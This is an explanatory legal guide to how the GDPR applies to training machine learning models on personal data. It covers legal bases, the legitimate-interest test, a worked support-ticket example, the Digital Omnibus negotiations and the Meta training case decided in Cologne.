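# What the GDPR requires of developers who train machine learning models on personal data

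## What does the GDPR regulate, and where does it apply in training a model?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on the use of information about people. It gives people rights over the information that others hold about them and places duties on the organisations that handle it. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016. It has applied in every member state since 25 May 2018, and it also covers Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

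The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) applies to any processing of personal data "wholly or partly by automated means". Training a model on personal data is automated processing, so the regulation covers it even though it never mentions machine learning.

### What counts as personal data

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person (the "data subject"). A name identifies someone directly, while a username, a phone number, a location or a combination of ordinary facts, such as a job title and a village, can do so indirectly. Under recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the regulation's articles, a person is identifiable if the organisation or anybody else could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and technology available. Data that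 were not personal can therefore become personal as technology improves.

If nobody can identify a person by such means, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it. Deleting names is rarely enough to make data anonymous. A developer who replaces each name with a code and keeps the key somewhere else has pseudonymised the data, which are still personal data for that developer. The GDPR does not cover information about companies or the dead, though member states may make their own rules for data about the dead.

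Public information can be personal data, so the GDPR covers a post that anyone can read if it relates to an identifiable person. National regulators agree common guidance through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which cover copying websites in bulk, list social media, discussion forums and personal blogs among the usual sources and apply the GDPR to them. The European Commission also tells companies that get data from somewhere other than the person to disclose whether the source was publicly accessible, which would make no sense if public data were exempt.

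The EU is negotiating whether to change the definition of personal data. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Under the proposed addition, shown in a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if somebody else can. A developer holding coded data without the key could then argue that the data is not personal data for it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release of 21 October, announced the member states' negotiating position, and White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the existing definition. They still have to agree on the text with the European Parliament, so as of December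 2026 the 2016 wording still applies.

### Who answers for the processing

"Processing" is almost as broad a term as "personal data". It covers any operation on the data, including collecting, storing, altering, consulting, using, disclosing, combining and erasing it.

The controller decides why and how personal data is processed and is responsible for compliance. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and instructions, under a written contract. A cloud company that rents out computers for training is a typical processor. Two organisations that make these decisions together are joint controllers. They must agree on who does what, but a data subject can exercise their rights against either one regardless of that agreement.

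In its scraping guidelines, the EDPB explains which company is a controller when one gathers the data and another trains on them. If the developer hires a scraper and dictates the sources and categories of data, the developer is generally the controller and the scraper may be a processor. If the developer obtains a dataset the scraper had already built for its own purposes, each is normally the controller for its own processing. If the two jointly decide to build a model and set the criteria for what to collect, they are joint controllers, even though one only scrapes and the other only trains.

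Who counts as the controller depends on what each party does, whatever the contract calls them. If a company hired to scrape data keeps a copy to train its own model, it becomes the controller for that use because it is making its own decisions about the data.

### One forum post, from web page to model

The models discussed here are very large mathematical functions. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers, which are more or less random before training. To train a language model, a program takes a piece of text, has the model predict the next word, compares the prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to make that word a little more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The result is a file of numbers that a computer can run to produce new text.

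Suppose a woman in Leuven posts on a gardening forum, under the name marta_vdb, that she is leaving her flat on Tiensestraat in March and wants to give away a lemon tree. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity like hers, but the exemption does not cover the company that runs the forum, which is a controller for the posts it stores.

First, the developer's crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, saves the page with Marta's post. This means the developer has collected and stored personal data, even though it only wanted Dutch sentences about plants.

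The developer then cleans the data, using software to strip out the page's formatting code, remove duplicates and perhaps delete usernames. Each of these steps is processing. Even without the username, a neighbour may be able to recognise her from the street, the month and the lemon tree, so the post may well remain personal data. If a filter discards the whole post, the developer has still collected, stored and erased it, and needed to do all three lawfully.

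The developer then trains the model with a program that reads Marta's sentences along with everyone else's and adjusts the weights. This is "use" in the plain sense of the word, so it is processing, even though no human reads the post.

Release is harder to classify. The developer may publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them and sell access to the model. Whether publishing the weights also discloses Marta's data depends on whether the weights are themselves personal data, which is disputed. Storing the training dataset, by contrast, is clearly processing for as long as the developer keeps it.

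Finally, people use the model. If somebody asks about lemon trees and the answer includes Marta's street, her data are being processed again. Some of what users type in will also be about themselves or other people. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the GDPR applies to personal data that a company collects while running a model, even if the model is anonymous.

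The EDPB groups all of this into two phases. Development covers everything before the model goes into use, including writing the code, gathering and cleaning the data, and training, and deployment covers everything to do with its use afterwards. France's regulator, the CNIL, makes the same distinction, and some respondents to its consultation objected. The CNIL replied in its *Summary of contributions* (2024) that the phases are separate processing, possibly by different organisations, and that they affect different people. For example, Marta is in the training data but may never use the product, while the customer who types the question may have no data in the training set.

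The EDPB is a little more cautious than CNIL about separating a model's development from its use. Where one company both develops and runs a model that retains personal data, the EDPB wants regulators to check case by case whether the two phases really have separate purposes. The split is a convenient way to sort the questions, but a developer cannot rely on it to keep mistakes in one phase from affecting the other.

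### The principles, and the impact assessment

Article 5 contains the principles that a controller must follow whenever it processes personal data:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: have a legal ground, treat people fairly and tell them what you are doing.
- Purpose limitation: collect data for specified purposes and do nothing incompatible with them later.
- Data minimisation: use only what is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose.
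- Accuracy: keep the data correct, and fix or erase what is wrong.
- Storage limitation: do not keep people identifiable for longer than the purpose requires.
- Integrity and confidentiality: protect the data against leaks, loss and misuse.
- Accountability: be able to demonstrate all of this.

The lawfulness principle requires a developer to have one of six legal bases. Private developers often choose legitimate interest, which has a three-step test. Accountability is difficult for developers who train on text scraped from a large part of the web, because they may not know whose data they hold. The EDPB acknowledges that it is "not obvious" how to meet the principle in that situation, but says developers must still meet it.

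When processing is likely to create a high risk for people, the controller must also carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before the processing starts. In this written analysis, the controller describes the processing and its purpose, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to the people concerned and sets out what it will do about them. If a high risk would remain that the controller cannot reduce, it must consult the regulator before going ahead. The regulator then has eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases.

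Training a model can reach that threshold, depending on the data and the scale. Article 35 makes an assessment compulsory in some cases, including large-scale processing of sensitive data such as health records, and each national regulator publishes its own list. The CNIL's *Carrying out an data protection impact assessment if necessary* (2024) states only that building a training dataset "can" create a high risk, and that the assessment is then mandatory. It may not be mandatory for a small dataset of harmless material. A developer scraping millions of pages would struggle to justify skipping it, since Article 35 requires developers to consider both new technology and large scale.

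Regulators have so far used different forms for this. The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) announced a common template in April, and the EDPB took comments on it until 9 June. Once the template is final, the national authorities are to adopt it or make their own compatible with it.

### Developers outside the EU

If a company has an establishment in the EU, the GDPR applies to processing in the context of that establishment's activities, even if the servers are outside the EU. An establishment can be a subsidiary, a branch or any other stable arrangement through which the company actually does business.

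The GDPR applies to a company with no presence in the EU when its processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU, even free of charge, or to monitoring their behaviour there. Their nationality is irrelevant. A website that is simply accessible to Europeans does not count as an offer, but prices in euros or a mention of European customers can be enough. A company covered in this way must normally appoint a representative in the EU. In its guidance on the law's territorial scope, the EDPB takes the view that once processing is covered, every provision of the GDPR applies to it.

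The GDPR may not cover a developer with no European office or customers that copies Marta's forum. Because the developer offers her no goods or services, the law applies only if the copying relates to monitoring her behaviour. Recital 24 describes monitoring as tracking people on the internet, including profiling them afterwards, and bulk collection of text for a language model does not clearly fit that description. The argument that the GDPR does not apply becomes much weaker once the developer starts selling the model in Europe.

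The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR, which it has amended since leaving the EU. The EU's AI Act is a separate law that is not meant to replace data protection rules, as CNIL notes in *Regulations on the protection of personal data*.

### Who decides, and which texts bind

Every member state has at least one supervisory authority, a regulator independent of the government. It handles complaints and can demand documents, inspect premises, ban processing, and order a company to erase data.

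A company that operates across several countries deals mainly with one regulator, the lead authority, in the country where it has its main EU establishment. This is usually its central administration. For a company run from Dublin, the lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, who have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects a serious objection, the dispute goes to the EDPB, whose members are the heads of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for the EU's own institutions. The EDPB settles the dispute by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it cannot reach a decision in time, and the lead authority has to follow the decision. In an emergency, another regulator can act alone on its own territory for up to three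 months. A developer with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority and may have to deal with every regulator separately.

Courts make the final decision on what the GDPR requires. Companies and individuals can challenge a regulator's decision in a national court, and a data subject can also sue a controller directly. When a national court is unsure what the GDPR means, it can refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose answer binds national courts across the Union.

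The regulation and the CJEU's judgments are binding, and an EDPB decision in a dispute binds the regulators involved. The EDPB's opinions and guidelines do not bind developers, but they carry more weight than ordinary guidance. For example, Ireland's regulator requested Opinion 28/2024 in September 2024 because the national authorities had no common position on AI models, and the EDPB expects those authorities to take "utmost account" of it. If one of them does not follow an opinion, another regulator or the Commission can bring the matter back to the EDPB for a binding decision. A developer can disagree with the EDPB but should expect to have to argue the case in court.

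The 2026 scraping guidelines carry even less authority for now, because the EDPB adopted them in July for public consultation and the final version may differ. CNIL's advice is useful mainly for showing what one influential regulator expects.

The GDPR sets two maximum fines. For breaking the Article 5 principles, processing without a legal basis, violating people's rights or defying a regulator's order, the maximum is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For failing in duties such as the impact assessment, it is €10 million or 2%, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €2 billion for training without a legal basis, and up to €1 billion for skipping the assessment. When setting the amount, regulators must consider factors including how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether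 it was deliberate and how far the company cooperated.

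## Which legal basis can a developer rely on to train on personal data?

A private developer that trains a large model on personal data will nearly always rely on legitimate interest. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases, and a controller needs only one, but the other five each have a condition that large-scale training seldom meets. The EDPB stresses in Opinion 28/2024 that the six bases are not ranked, so a developer can choose legitimate interest without first trying to get consent, but it has to pass a three-step test.

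### Why consent, contract and the rest seldom fit

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The controller must be able to prove it, and the person can withdraw it at any time. A developer that pays 300 volunteers to record their voices can meet these conditions. Consent is not workable for a developer that copies a gardening forum, because it does not know who a user like marta_vdb is and has no practical way to ask her or the millions of other people in its dataset.

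A company that trains on its own users' data can ask for their consent. That consent is unlikely to be freely given if users who refuse lose access to a service that could run without the training. Users can also withdraw their consent after the training is over. Withdrawal does not make the earlier training unlawful, but the company has to stop using that person's data from then on.

The contract basis covers processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person whose data is processed. It doesn't cover Marta's data, because she has no contract with the developer. Customers do have a contract, but the CJEU held in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook combining its users' data with data from other websites and apps, that the processing must be objectively indispensable for a purpose integral to the contract. A phone company can supply a phone line without training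 a model on its customers' complaints. Contract is a better fit where the training is itself the service, as when a singer pays a company to build a synthetic copy of her own voice.

The other three bases are narrower still:

- Legal obligation applies when EU or national law requires the processing, and hardly any law orders a company to train a model.
- Vital interests concern matters of life and death. A medical model that might help future patients is probably too remote.
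- Public task needs a foundation in law. A public hospital or university may have one, but a private company rarely does. Public authorities cannot use legitimate interest when performing their tasks, so a ministry that wants to train a model will usually have to look here.

### An interest that is lawful, precise and real

A developer can rely on legitimate interest only if it meets three conditions. It must pursue a legitimate interest, its own or a third party's. The processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people whose data is used must not override it. The developer must assess these conditions and write down its reasoning before the processing starts.

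The main guidance on legitimate interest is the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), adopted in final form on 10 November 2026. Opinion 28/2024 builds on the 2024 draft of these guidelines. In the final version, the EDPB warns controllers against treating legitimate interest as a last resort and against choosing it automatically because it looks less demanding. In the commentary *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, the lawyer Wery (2026) reads the final version as softening the EDPB's doctrine while leaving some ambiguities. The EDPB's draft scraping guidelines apply the same three conditions for legitimate interest to generative AI.

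An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and real and present. The EDPB gives three examples from AI: developing a conversational agent to assist users, detecting fraudulent content or behaviour, and improving threat detection in an information system. A stated interest in "exploring what AI could do for us" would be too vague, and keeping data in case a model someday needs them would be speculative.

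The developer's interest must be lawful under other laws as well as data protection law. The EDPB lists the AI Act's ban on manipulative systems and the EU's copyright rules among those that can make an interest unlawful. A developer whose copying infringes copyright may therefore fail the lawfulness requirement before its interest is weighed against people's privacy.

A commercial interest can be a legitimate interest. For some years the Dutch regulator held that an interest counted only if the law recognised it, and it fined the Dutch tennis association €525,000 for selling members' details to two sponsors, a sports retailer and a gambling company. The association challenged the fine, and the Dutch court referred the question to the CJEU. On 4 October 2024 the CJEU held that an interest does not have to be named in a statute, as long as it is not contrary to the law (case C-621/22). The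 judgment confirmed that purely commercial interests can qualify, as Privacy Laws & Business' *New EDPB guidelines on legitimate interest open for comment* (2024) reported. The interest is therefore the easiest of the three conditions for a developer to meet, though the tennis association still had to meet the other two.

### Necessity

Processing is necessary only if it will achieve the purpose and there is no less intrusive way to achieve it. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU tied necessity to data minimisation, so the amount of data matters as well as the kind. The EDPB considers the use of personal data unnecessary if a model trained without it would achieve the purpose.

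More real data will often make a model slightly better, so it matters how good the alternative to using it has to be. Suppose an assistant trained on invented customer questions resolves 78% of enquiries, and one trained on real questions resolves 83%. Under the EDPB's final guidelines, the test is whether other means could reasonably achieve the interest "just as effectively", so the developer can argue that it needs the real questions.

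The EDPB quotes a stricter view from Advocate General Poiares Maduro's 2008 opinion to the CJEU on a German register of foreign nationals. He thought the alternative only had to "perform adequately", even if it was not the best available. Under that test, the real questions would be unnecessary if 78% is adequate. The "just as effectively" formula is the safer guide, since the CJEU uses it and an advocate general's opinion is not binding. But the word "reasonably" leaves a regulator room to disregard a small gain in accuracy, and Advocate General Rantos wrote in the Meta case that being useful to the controller is not enough.

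The tennis judgment also creates a difficulty for companies that hold data about their own customers. The CJEU pointed out that the association could have told its members about the sale in advance and asked whether they agreed. The EDPB does not go so far as to treat asking as a less intrusive alternative in every case. It treats the direct relationship as one factor in the assessment and notes that the judgment was about passing data to third parties. A stricter reading would have the perverse result that only developers who train on data about people they cannot reach could rely on legitimate interest. A company training a model for its own use can fairly argue that its case is different from the association's, but it should still be able to explain why it did not ask its customers.

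### The balancing test

In the last step, the developer weighs its interest against the interests, rights and freedoms of the people whose data it uses. There is no formula for this, but the EDPB considers the impact on those people and what they could reasonably expect. It then allows the developer to change the outcome in its favour by adding extra safeguards.

The impact on people depends partly on the kind of data. Health, religion and the other special categories have their own rules, but leaked financial or location data can also cause serious harm. Impact also depends on the scale of the processing, whether the developer combines datasets, and whether the people are children or otherwise vulnerable. Harm may come much later, for example if somebody extracts a person's details from the finished model. The EDPB also considers effects on society, such as people censoring themselves because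 they believe companies are copying everything they write. Benefits count in the developer's favour. For example, a model that gives disabled customers better access to a service may help some of the people whose data trained it.

If the model processes data about its later users as well as the people in the training data, the developer must consider the risks to each group separately. A benefit to users does not automatically make up for a risk to somebody like Marta.

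Reasonable expectations depend on when and in what context the data were collected. Relevant facts include whether the person made the data public, whether they have any relationship with the developer, what privacy settings the site offered, and whether they know that the data are online. Meeting the legal duty to inform people or adding a paragraph about AI to a privacy policy is not enough to create a reasonable expectation. Otherwise, a company could make any use of data "expected" by announcing it.

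In the Meta judgment, the CJEU did not rule out "product improvement" as a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this interest could override users' rights, especially those of children, given the scale of Facebook's processing, its impact, and the fact that users could not reasonably expect it. This matters to developers because they often describe training as product improvement, although the case concerned Facebook's tracking across other sites, not model training.

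### Why complying with the law does not count as mitigation

If the balance seems to go against the developer, the developer can add mitigating measures and weigh again. The EDPB excludes measures that the GDPR already requires of every controller, whatever its legal basis, such as securing data and discarding what is not needed. The balancing test is meant to determine whether the processing is still too intrusive with those measures in place. Counting them again as mitigation would let almost any company that obeyed the rest of the GDPR pass.

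A measure also doesn't count as an extra safeguard if the developer needed it to pass the necessity test. For example, the processing may pass that test only because the developer removed names from the dataset.

What remains is whatever goes further than the law. The EDPB's suggestions include:

- replacing names and email addresses with fake ones where the model does not need the real ones;
- leaving a gap between collecting the data and training, so that people have time to react;
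- letting people opt out without giving a reason;
- erasing data on request even where the law would allow the developer to keep them;
- letting people report that a model has reproduced their data, so that the developer can investigate;
- publishing more about the datasets than the transparency rules demand.

Whether a measure goes beyond what the law requires depends on the case. Using fake names might be an extra safeguard for one developer but required by data minimisation for another, so the assessment has to explain why each measure exceeds the legal requirements in the case at hand.

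### A worked example: training on support tickets

Suppose a broadband company has 400,000 support tickets from the past eight years and wants to train an assistant to answer customers' questions. Its first plan is to train on the whole archive as it stands, without telling anyone.

The company's interest in answering customers faster and spending less on support is legitimate. Both aims are lawful and real, and the plan closely resembles the EDPB's example of a conversational agent.

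The plan starts to fail at the necessity test. Tickets from eight years ago describe routers and tariffs that the company no longer sells. The assistant can explain how late payment works without knowing that a Mr Peeters of Ghent was two months behind on his bill. The company has not checked whether training on its manuals and some invented questions would produce an equally good assistant.

The plan does worse on the balancing test, which it fails. Customers wrote in to get their internet repaired, and most would not have expected the company to train a model on their messages. The tickets contain addresses, payment problems and occasional remarks about why someone will be away from home. The assistant will talk to the public and might repeat these details. Faster support is a real benefit, but it does not outweigh these concerns.

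For its second plan, the company tests an assistant built from manuals and invented questions. The assistant does noticeably worse on the muddled descriptions of faults that people actually give, and the company records the results. The company then limits the dataset to two years of technical tickets, removes names, addresses and account numbers, and leaves out billing disputes. It emails every customer six weeks before training. The table shows how much each measure helps.

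| Measure | Does it count in the balance? |
|---|---|
| Removing old tickets, names and billing disputes | No. Data minimisation and the necessity test already require it. |
| Telling customers about the new use | No. The GDPR's transparency rules require it. |
| Waiting six weeks before training | Yes. It gives customers time to act. |
| Opt-out by one click, with no reason needed | Yes. The ordinary right to object depends on the person's particular situation. |
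| Erasing a customer's tickets on request, even where the law would let the company keep them | Yes. |
| Filtering personal details out of the assistant's answers | Probably, unless the company's security duties already require it. |

Even the measures that earn no credit help the company. The smaller dataset reduces the impact on customers, so there is less to weigh against the company's interest. With the opt-out, the delay and the other measures added, the second plan would probably pass. A regulator could still disagree, for example if the email was easy to mistake for advertising and hardly anyone opened it.

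Because customers supplied the data for a different purpose, the company must also show under Article 6(4) that training is compatible with that purpose, unless it has their consent or a specific law to rely on. The factors, which overlap with those in the balancing test, are the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for people and the safeguards. Using support tickets to improve support is much easier to justify than using them to train a general chatbot for sale to other companies.

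### Is legitimate interest too elastic?

The developer carries out this assessment itself, and often nobody outside the company will see it until a regulator asks. The developer also chooses how to describe its interest, and "helping customers" sounds weightier than "cutting the support budget", even if the project is identical. The comparison tends to favour large projects, because the benefit of a popular model is easy to see while the harm is small for each of millions of people, most of whom will never learn that they were in the data. Two careful lawyers could apply the test to the same dataset and reach opposite conclusions.

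The main argument against requiring consent is that it would end most training on text from the web. Even a developer who could contact every author would still need consent from the people those authors mention. If Marta's post named the neighbour who looks after the lemon tree, Marta could not consent on the neighbour's behalf. The developer would have to find everyone mentioned on every page or reliably remove all mentions of them. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, favours writing legitimate interest into the law for AI training, arguing that legal uncertainty has hindered European developers.

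People also disagree about who would gain from each legal basis. A consent rule could favour companies with hundreds of millions of logged-in users, because they can ask those users directly. The Austrian privacy group noyb believes that a broad legitimate interest basis also favours these companies. In noyb's *AI* (2026), its founder Max Schrems argues that this basis most benefits the companies that have already collected the most data.

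The objection about elasticity is a good one, but a consent rule would be a poor remedy for scraped text because it would amount to a ban. It would be much more workable for data a company holds about its own customers, because the company could ask them. The broadband company would lose some tickets and end up with a less representative sample, but it could still train its assistant.

### The Digital Omnibus: from Article 88c to Article 88bis

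In November 2025 the European Commission tried to settle the argument with its Digital Omnibus proposal, which included a new Article 88c recognising the development and operation of AI as a potential legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, necessity and the balancing test would still apply, and controllers would have to show safeguards including data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object. Osborne Clarke saw this and the related changes as a clarification rather than a fundamental reversal of policy. In Joint Opinion 2/2026 on the package, issued in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor were open to the idea, provided that it came with safeguards.

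The member states were less keen. The Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) records that Latvia raised concerns in March about Articles 88a to 88c and the GDPR's technological neutrality. The GDPR applies the same rules whatever technology a controller uses, and a special clause for AI would depart from that. A Council draft dated 15 April rejected Article 88c, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as closed.

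Denmark complained in June that without Article 88c it was hard to see any real simplification for AI, according to the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026). The Council was due to agree its position in late June, but a group of states led by Germany asked for more time and the item came off the agenda, as the industry association AAVIT reported in *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency in July, and by September a leaked Irish draft had brought the clause back as Article 88bis. Teachers' unions were among those who protested, in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026).

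Several governments still objected in early October. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify their use of real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia repeated the point about neutrality. On 21 October, the Council nevertheless adopted a position that includes Article 88bis.

#### Does the balancing test survive?

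noyb thinks that Article 88bis would largely settle the balance in advance. On its reading, the law would automatically assume that a company using or training AI has an overriding legitimate interest, and Schrems calls the result "a digital expropriation of Europeans". Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads the same text the other way. By that account the article allows processing for the development and operation of AI on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), and the balancing test remains because it is part of Article 6(1)(f).

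Cornelißen has the better legal argument. Article 6(1)(f) makes legitimate interest available "except where such interests are overridden" by those of the data subject. A clause that refers developers to Article 6(1)(f) therefore includes that exception, unless it also states whose interests prevail. The phrase noyb quotes from the Council's text, "in the context of AI", determines how much processing the article covers, not the outcome of the balancing test. noyb's own wording also varies. In *KI* (September 2026), it wrote both that companies would not have to weigh interests case by case and that the weighing would favour AI in almost every case. The second claim is a prediction about how regulators and courts would decide, and it could come true even if the law still requires the test.

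noyb's complaint about safeguards is stronger. It points out that the Council's version refers to Article 21, the existing right to object, and to Article 24, the general duty to put the GDPR into practice, both of which apply already. The Commission's version had promised an *unconditional* right to object. If the Council's version became law, a developer would find it easier to establish its interest and people would get little in return. Cornelißen does note one possible gain, which is that the right to object would cover AI processing on any legal basis.

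#### How Germany voted, and what happens next

Sources disagree about Germany's vote. noyb wrote that the Council approved the change with Germany's support, but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Rudl's account is probably right about the vote, because it is more specific and gives a German objection, the lack of a prior impact assessment. noyb may have meant only that Germany supported the AI clause, which is compatible with voting against the whole package. In September, noyb had reported that Germany welcomed that clause and wanted to go further by restricting people's rights to information and correction.

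The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can start negotiating with the Council only after that. Its two lead negotiators disagree strongly. According to Stroebele Romero, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand rules out any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party wants "a real deregulation agenda". In early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments. A developer that starts training this winter therefore has to pass the three-step test as it stands.

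## May a social media company train on its own users' posts?

A social media company can probably train on its users' posts if it uses only adults' public posts, tells users well in advance and lets them refuse. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began training on European users' posts in May 2025, and LinkedIn followed in November. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for both companies, asked for changes and then let them start. A German court refused to stop Meta, but it had only eleven days to decide and held no full trial, so its judgment is a weaker precedent than one reached after a full trial.

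Unlike a scraper, a platform can write to all its users and give each one a way to opt out. But the platform collected their posts to show them to other people, so it also faces a legal question that a scraper collecting posts for training does not, which is whether training is compatible with the original purpose.

### Is training compatible with the reason people posted?

Suppose Marta, the gardener from Leuven, also has a Facebook account. In 2012 she posted a public photo of her brother Joris beside the lemon tree, with a line about his new job. Facebook stored the photo to show it to other people. To train on it without her consent, Meta has to pass the same compatibility test under Article 6(4) that applied to the broadband company's use of its support tickets.

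For Marta's photo, some factors favour Meta and others do not. The link between the purposes is weak, because displaying a photo has little to do with training a model. The link would be closer if the model only wrote captions for Facebook users, and more remote if anybody could download the model and use it for anything. The context helps Meta a little, since Marta chose to make the post public, but in 2012 that meant only that strangers might see it. News of a new job is fairly harmless information. The training will probably not affect her, although a model can sometimes retain what it was trained on, and the company cannot easily remove it. An opt-out and the removal of names would count in Meta's favour.

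Training on new posts is easier to justify. If the platform tells Marta that it trains on public posts before she publishes one, training is among the purposes for which it collects that post. The platform still needs a legal basis, but it doesn't have to show that training is compatible with an earlier purpose. It cannot avoid that requirement for the 2012 photo by rewriting its privacy policy now.

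Lawyers disagree about whether a company that passes the compatibility test still needs a separate legal basis for training. Recital 50 of the GDPR says that a compatible use does not need one. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne, which heard the case against Meta, considered that Article 6(4) is not itself a legal basis, so the company still needs one under Article 6. The court's view is safer and makes more sense. A platform typically hosts posts under its contract with the user. If compatibility were enough, the platform could rely on that contract to train a model, even though hosting a photo does not require training one.

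Compatibility got little attention in the Meta case. The DPC mentioned that Meta had updated a compatibility assessment but did not describe its contents. In Cologne, the claimant focused on other points, and the court dealt with the age of the posts when it asked what users could reasonably expect.

### Meta's plan, pause and restart

Meta told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2024 that it wanted to train its large language model on public content shared by adults, according to the commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). Users learned of the plan from emails about a change to the privacy policy. They could object, but the form was hard to find. Media outlets and content creators published step-by-step guides to it, according to *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025). On 6 June, noyb announced complaints in eleven countries, arguing among other things that the new policy would also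 allow Meta to use non-public data. Meta replied on 10 June that it would use only public content and that training would start on 26 June. The DPC also raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan before that date.

During the pause, the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models. Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December, set general criteria and did not rule on Meta's plan.

Meta then revised its proposal and announced on 14 April 2025 that it would start training on 27 May. The DPC consulted the other European authorities and made recommendations. According to the DPC, Meta gave users more notice, simplified the objection form and made it work inside the apps. Meta also updated its measures for removing identifying details and filtering the model's outputs, and revised its notices and risk assessments. The DPC required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working.

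Unlike the notices and the impact assessment, the objection form counts as an extra safeguard in the balancing test because users can object without giving a reason.

The commentary *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data* takes the DPC's statement to imply that the DPC did not object to Meta's plan, including its reliance on legitimate interest. This is a fair reading, but the DPC did not say in it that the training was lawful. The DPC had issued no formal decision and could still open an investigation.

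### The Cologne judgment of 23 May 2025

The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, applied for an injunction on 12 May. In urgent proceedings, a German court makes only a summary assessment. Meta had to show that its version of the facts was more likely than not, and the judges could not refer questions to the CJEU. The association limited its case to public content, so the court did not rule on training with people's conversations with Meta's AI. On 23 May the court rejected the application. It applied the three-step test and accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis.

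#### Necessity

The association argued that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or train only on what people typed to its assistant. It also wanted Meta to justify using each item of data. According to *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, the court accepted Meta's reply that less intrusive options would produce an "inferior product". Meta had said it wanted the model to fit regional customs, and the court thought Meta very likely needed European users' posts for this.

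The court also refused to examine the data item by item. The EDPB accepts that legitimate interest can support AI training, and the judges reasoned that this would mean nothing if developers had to meet an impossible condition. They considered scraping the web a more intrusive alternative, because Meta's safeguards for its own users would not apply to it.

Max Schrems of noyb thinks Meta could have asked users for their consent. In Arab News' *Meta faces row over plan to use European data for AI*, he called the idea that Meta needs everyone's data from the past 20 years "totally absurd". He estimated that consent from 10% of its roughly 400 million European users would be enough.

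That would be 40 million people, and a model could very likely learn how Germans write from the German share of them. The Maltese or Estonian share might be too small for a model to learn those languages. Meta could have tested this by training small models on both amounts of data, but the court could not have ordered such a test in eleven days. Users' consent would also not cover other people who appear in their posts, such as Joris.

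#### Public posts and what users could expect

The court gave a lot of weight to the posts already being public. Anyone could read them and search engines could find them, so training would not normally expose anybody to new social or professional harm. But it accepted that a model may memorise and repeat personal details, and that deleting something from a trained model is difficult.

The court was stricter about users' expectations. It found that users could expect Meta to train only on posts published from 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement. Before then, many people had never heard of training a model. The court added that the industry's practice of scraping the web could not determine what users should expect, and that training went well beyond the "product improvement" a user might anticipate. Meta's own terms prohibited scraping, which gave users a further reason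 to think that nobody would use their posts for training.

The chosen date is generous to Meta, because Meta withdrew the June 2024 plan within days, and a user who read about the pause could reasonably have concluded that the plan had been dropped. According to the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, whom the court heard as an expert authority, would have preferred 27 May 2025. heise's *Urgent decision* reported instead that he accepted training on posts from mid-2024 onwards, but the judgment is the better record of what he told the court.

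For posts older than June 2024, the court could not rely on users' expectations. It still found for Meta, because users could object and because it considered Meta's interest very important. It supported the second reason by citing the EU's aim, stated in the AI Act, of leading the world in safe and trustworthy AI. The court acknowledged that the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, so this is an odd use of it. An aim of EU industrial policy does not obviously make one company's commercial interest outweigh the privacy of someone who posted in 2012.

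#### De-identification

Meta said it would remove direct identifiers before training, which heise's *Cologne ruling* lists as full names, email and postal addresses, phone numbers, user IDs, national identification numbers, payment card and bank details, number plates and IP addresses. Meta would then break the text into fragments and store them in no particular order. Both sides agreed that these steps did not make the data anonymous, but the court expected them to lower the risk.

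Faces would remain visible. If Marta's caption named Joris, Meta's software should remove his name, but the picture of him would stay in the dataset with the remark about his job.

#### The objection form

A Facebook user could make all past posts non-public with a single setting, and an Instagram user could make the whole account private. The court thought it important that users could also keep their posts public and object only to training, since some people need to be visible. It considered six weeks long enough to decide and found the objection form simple to use.

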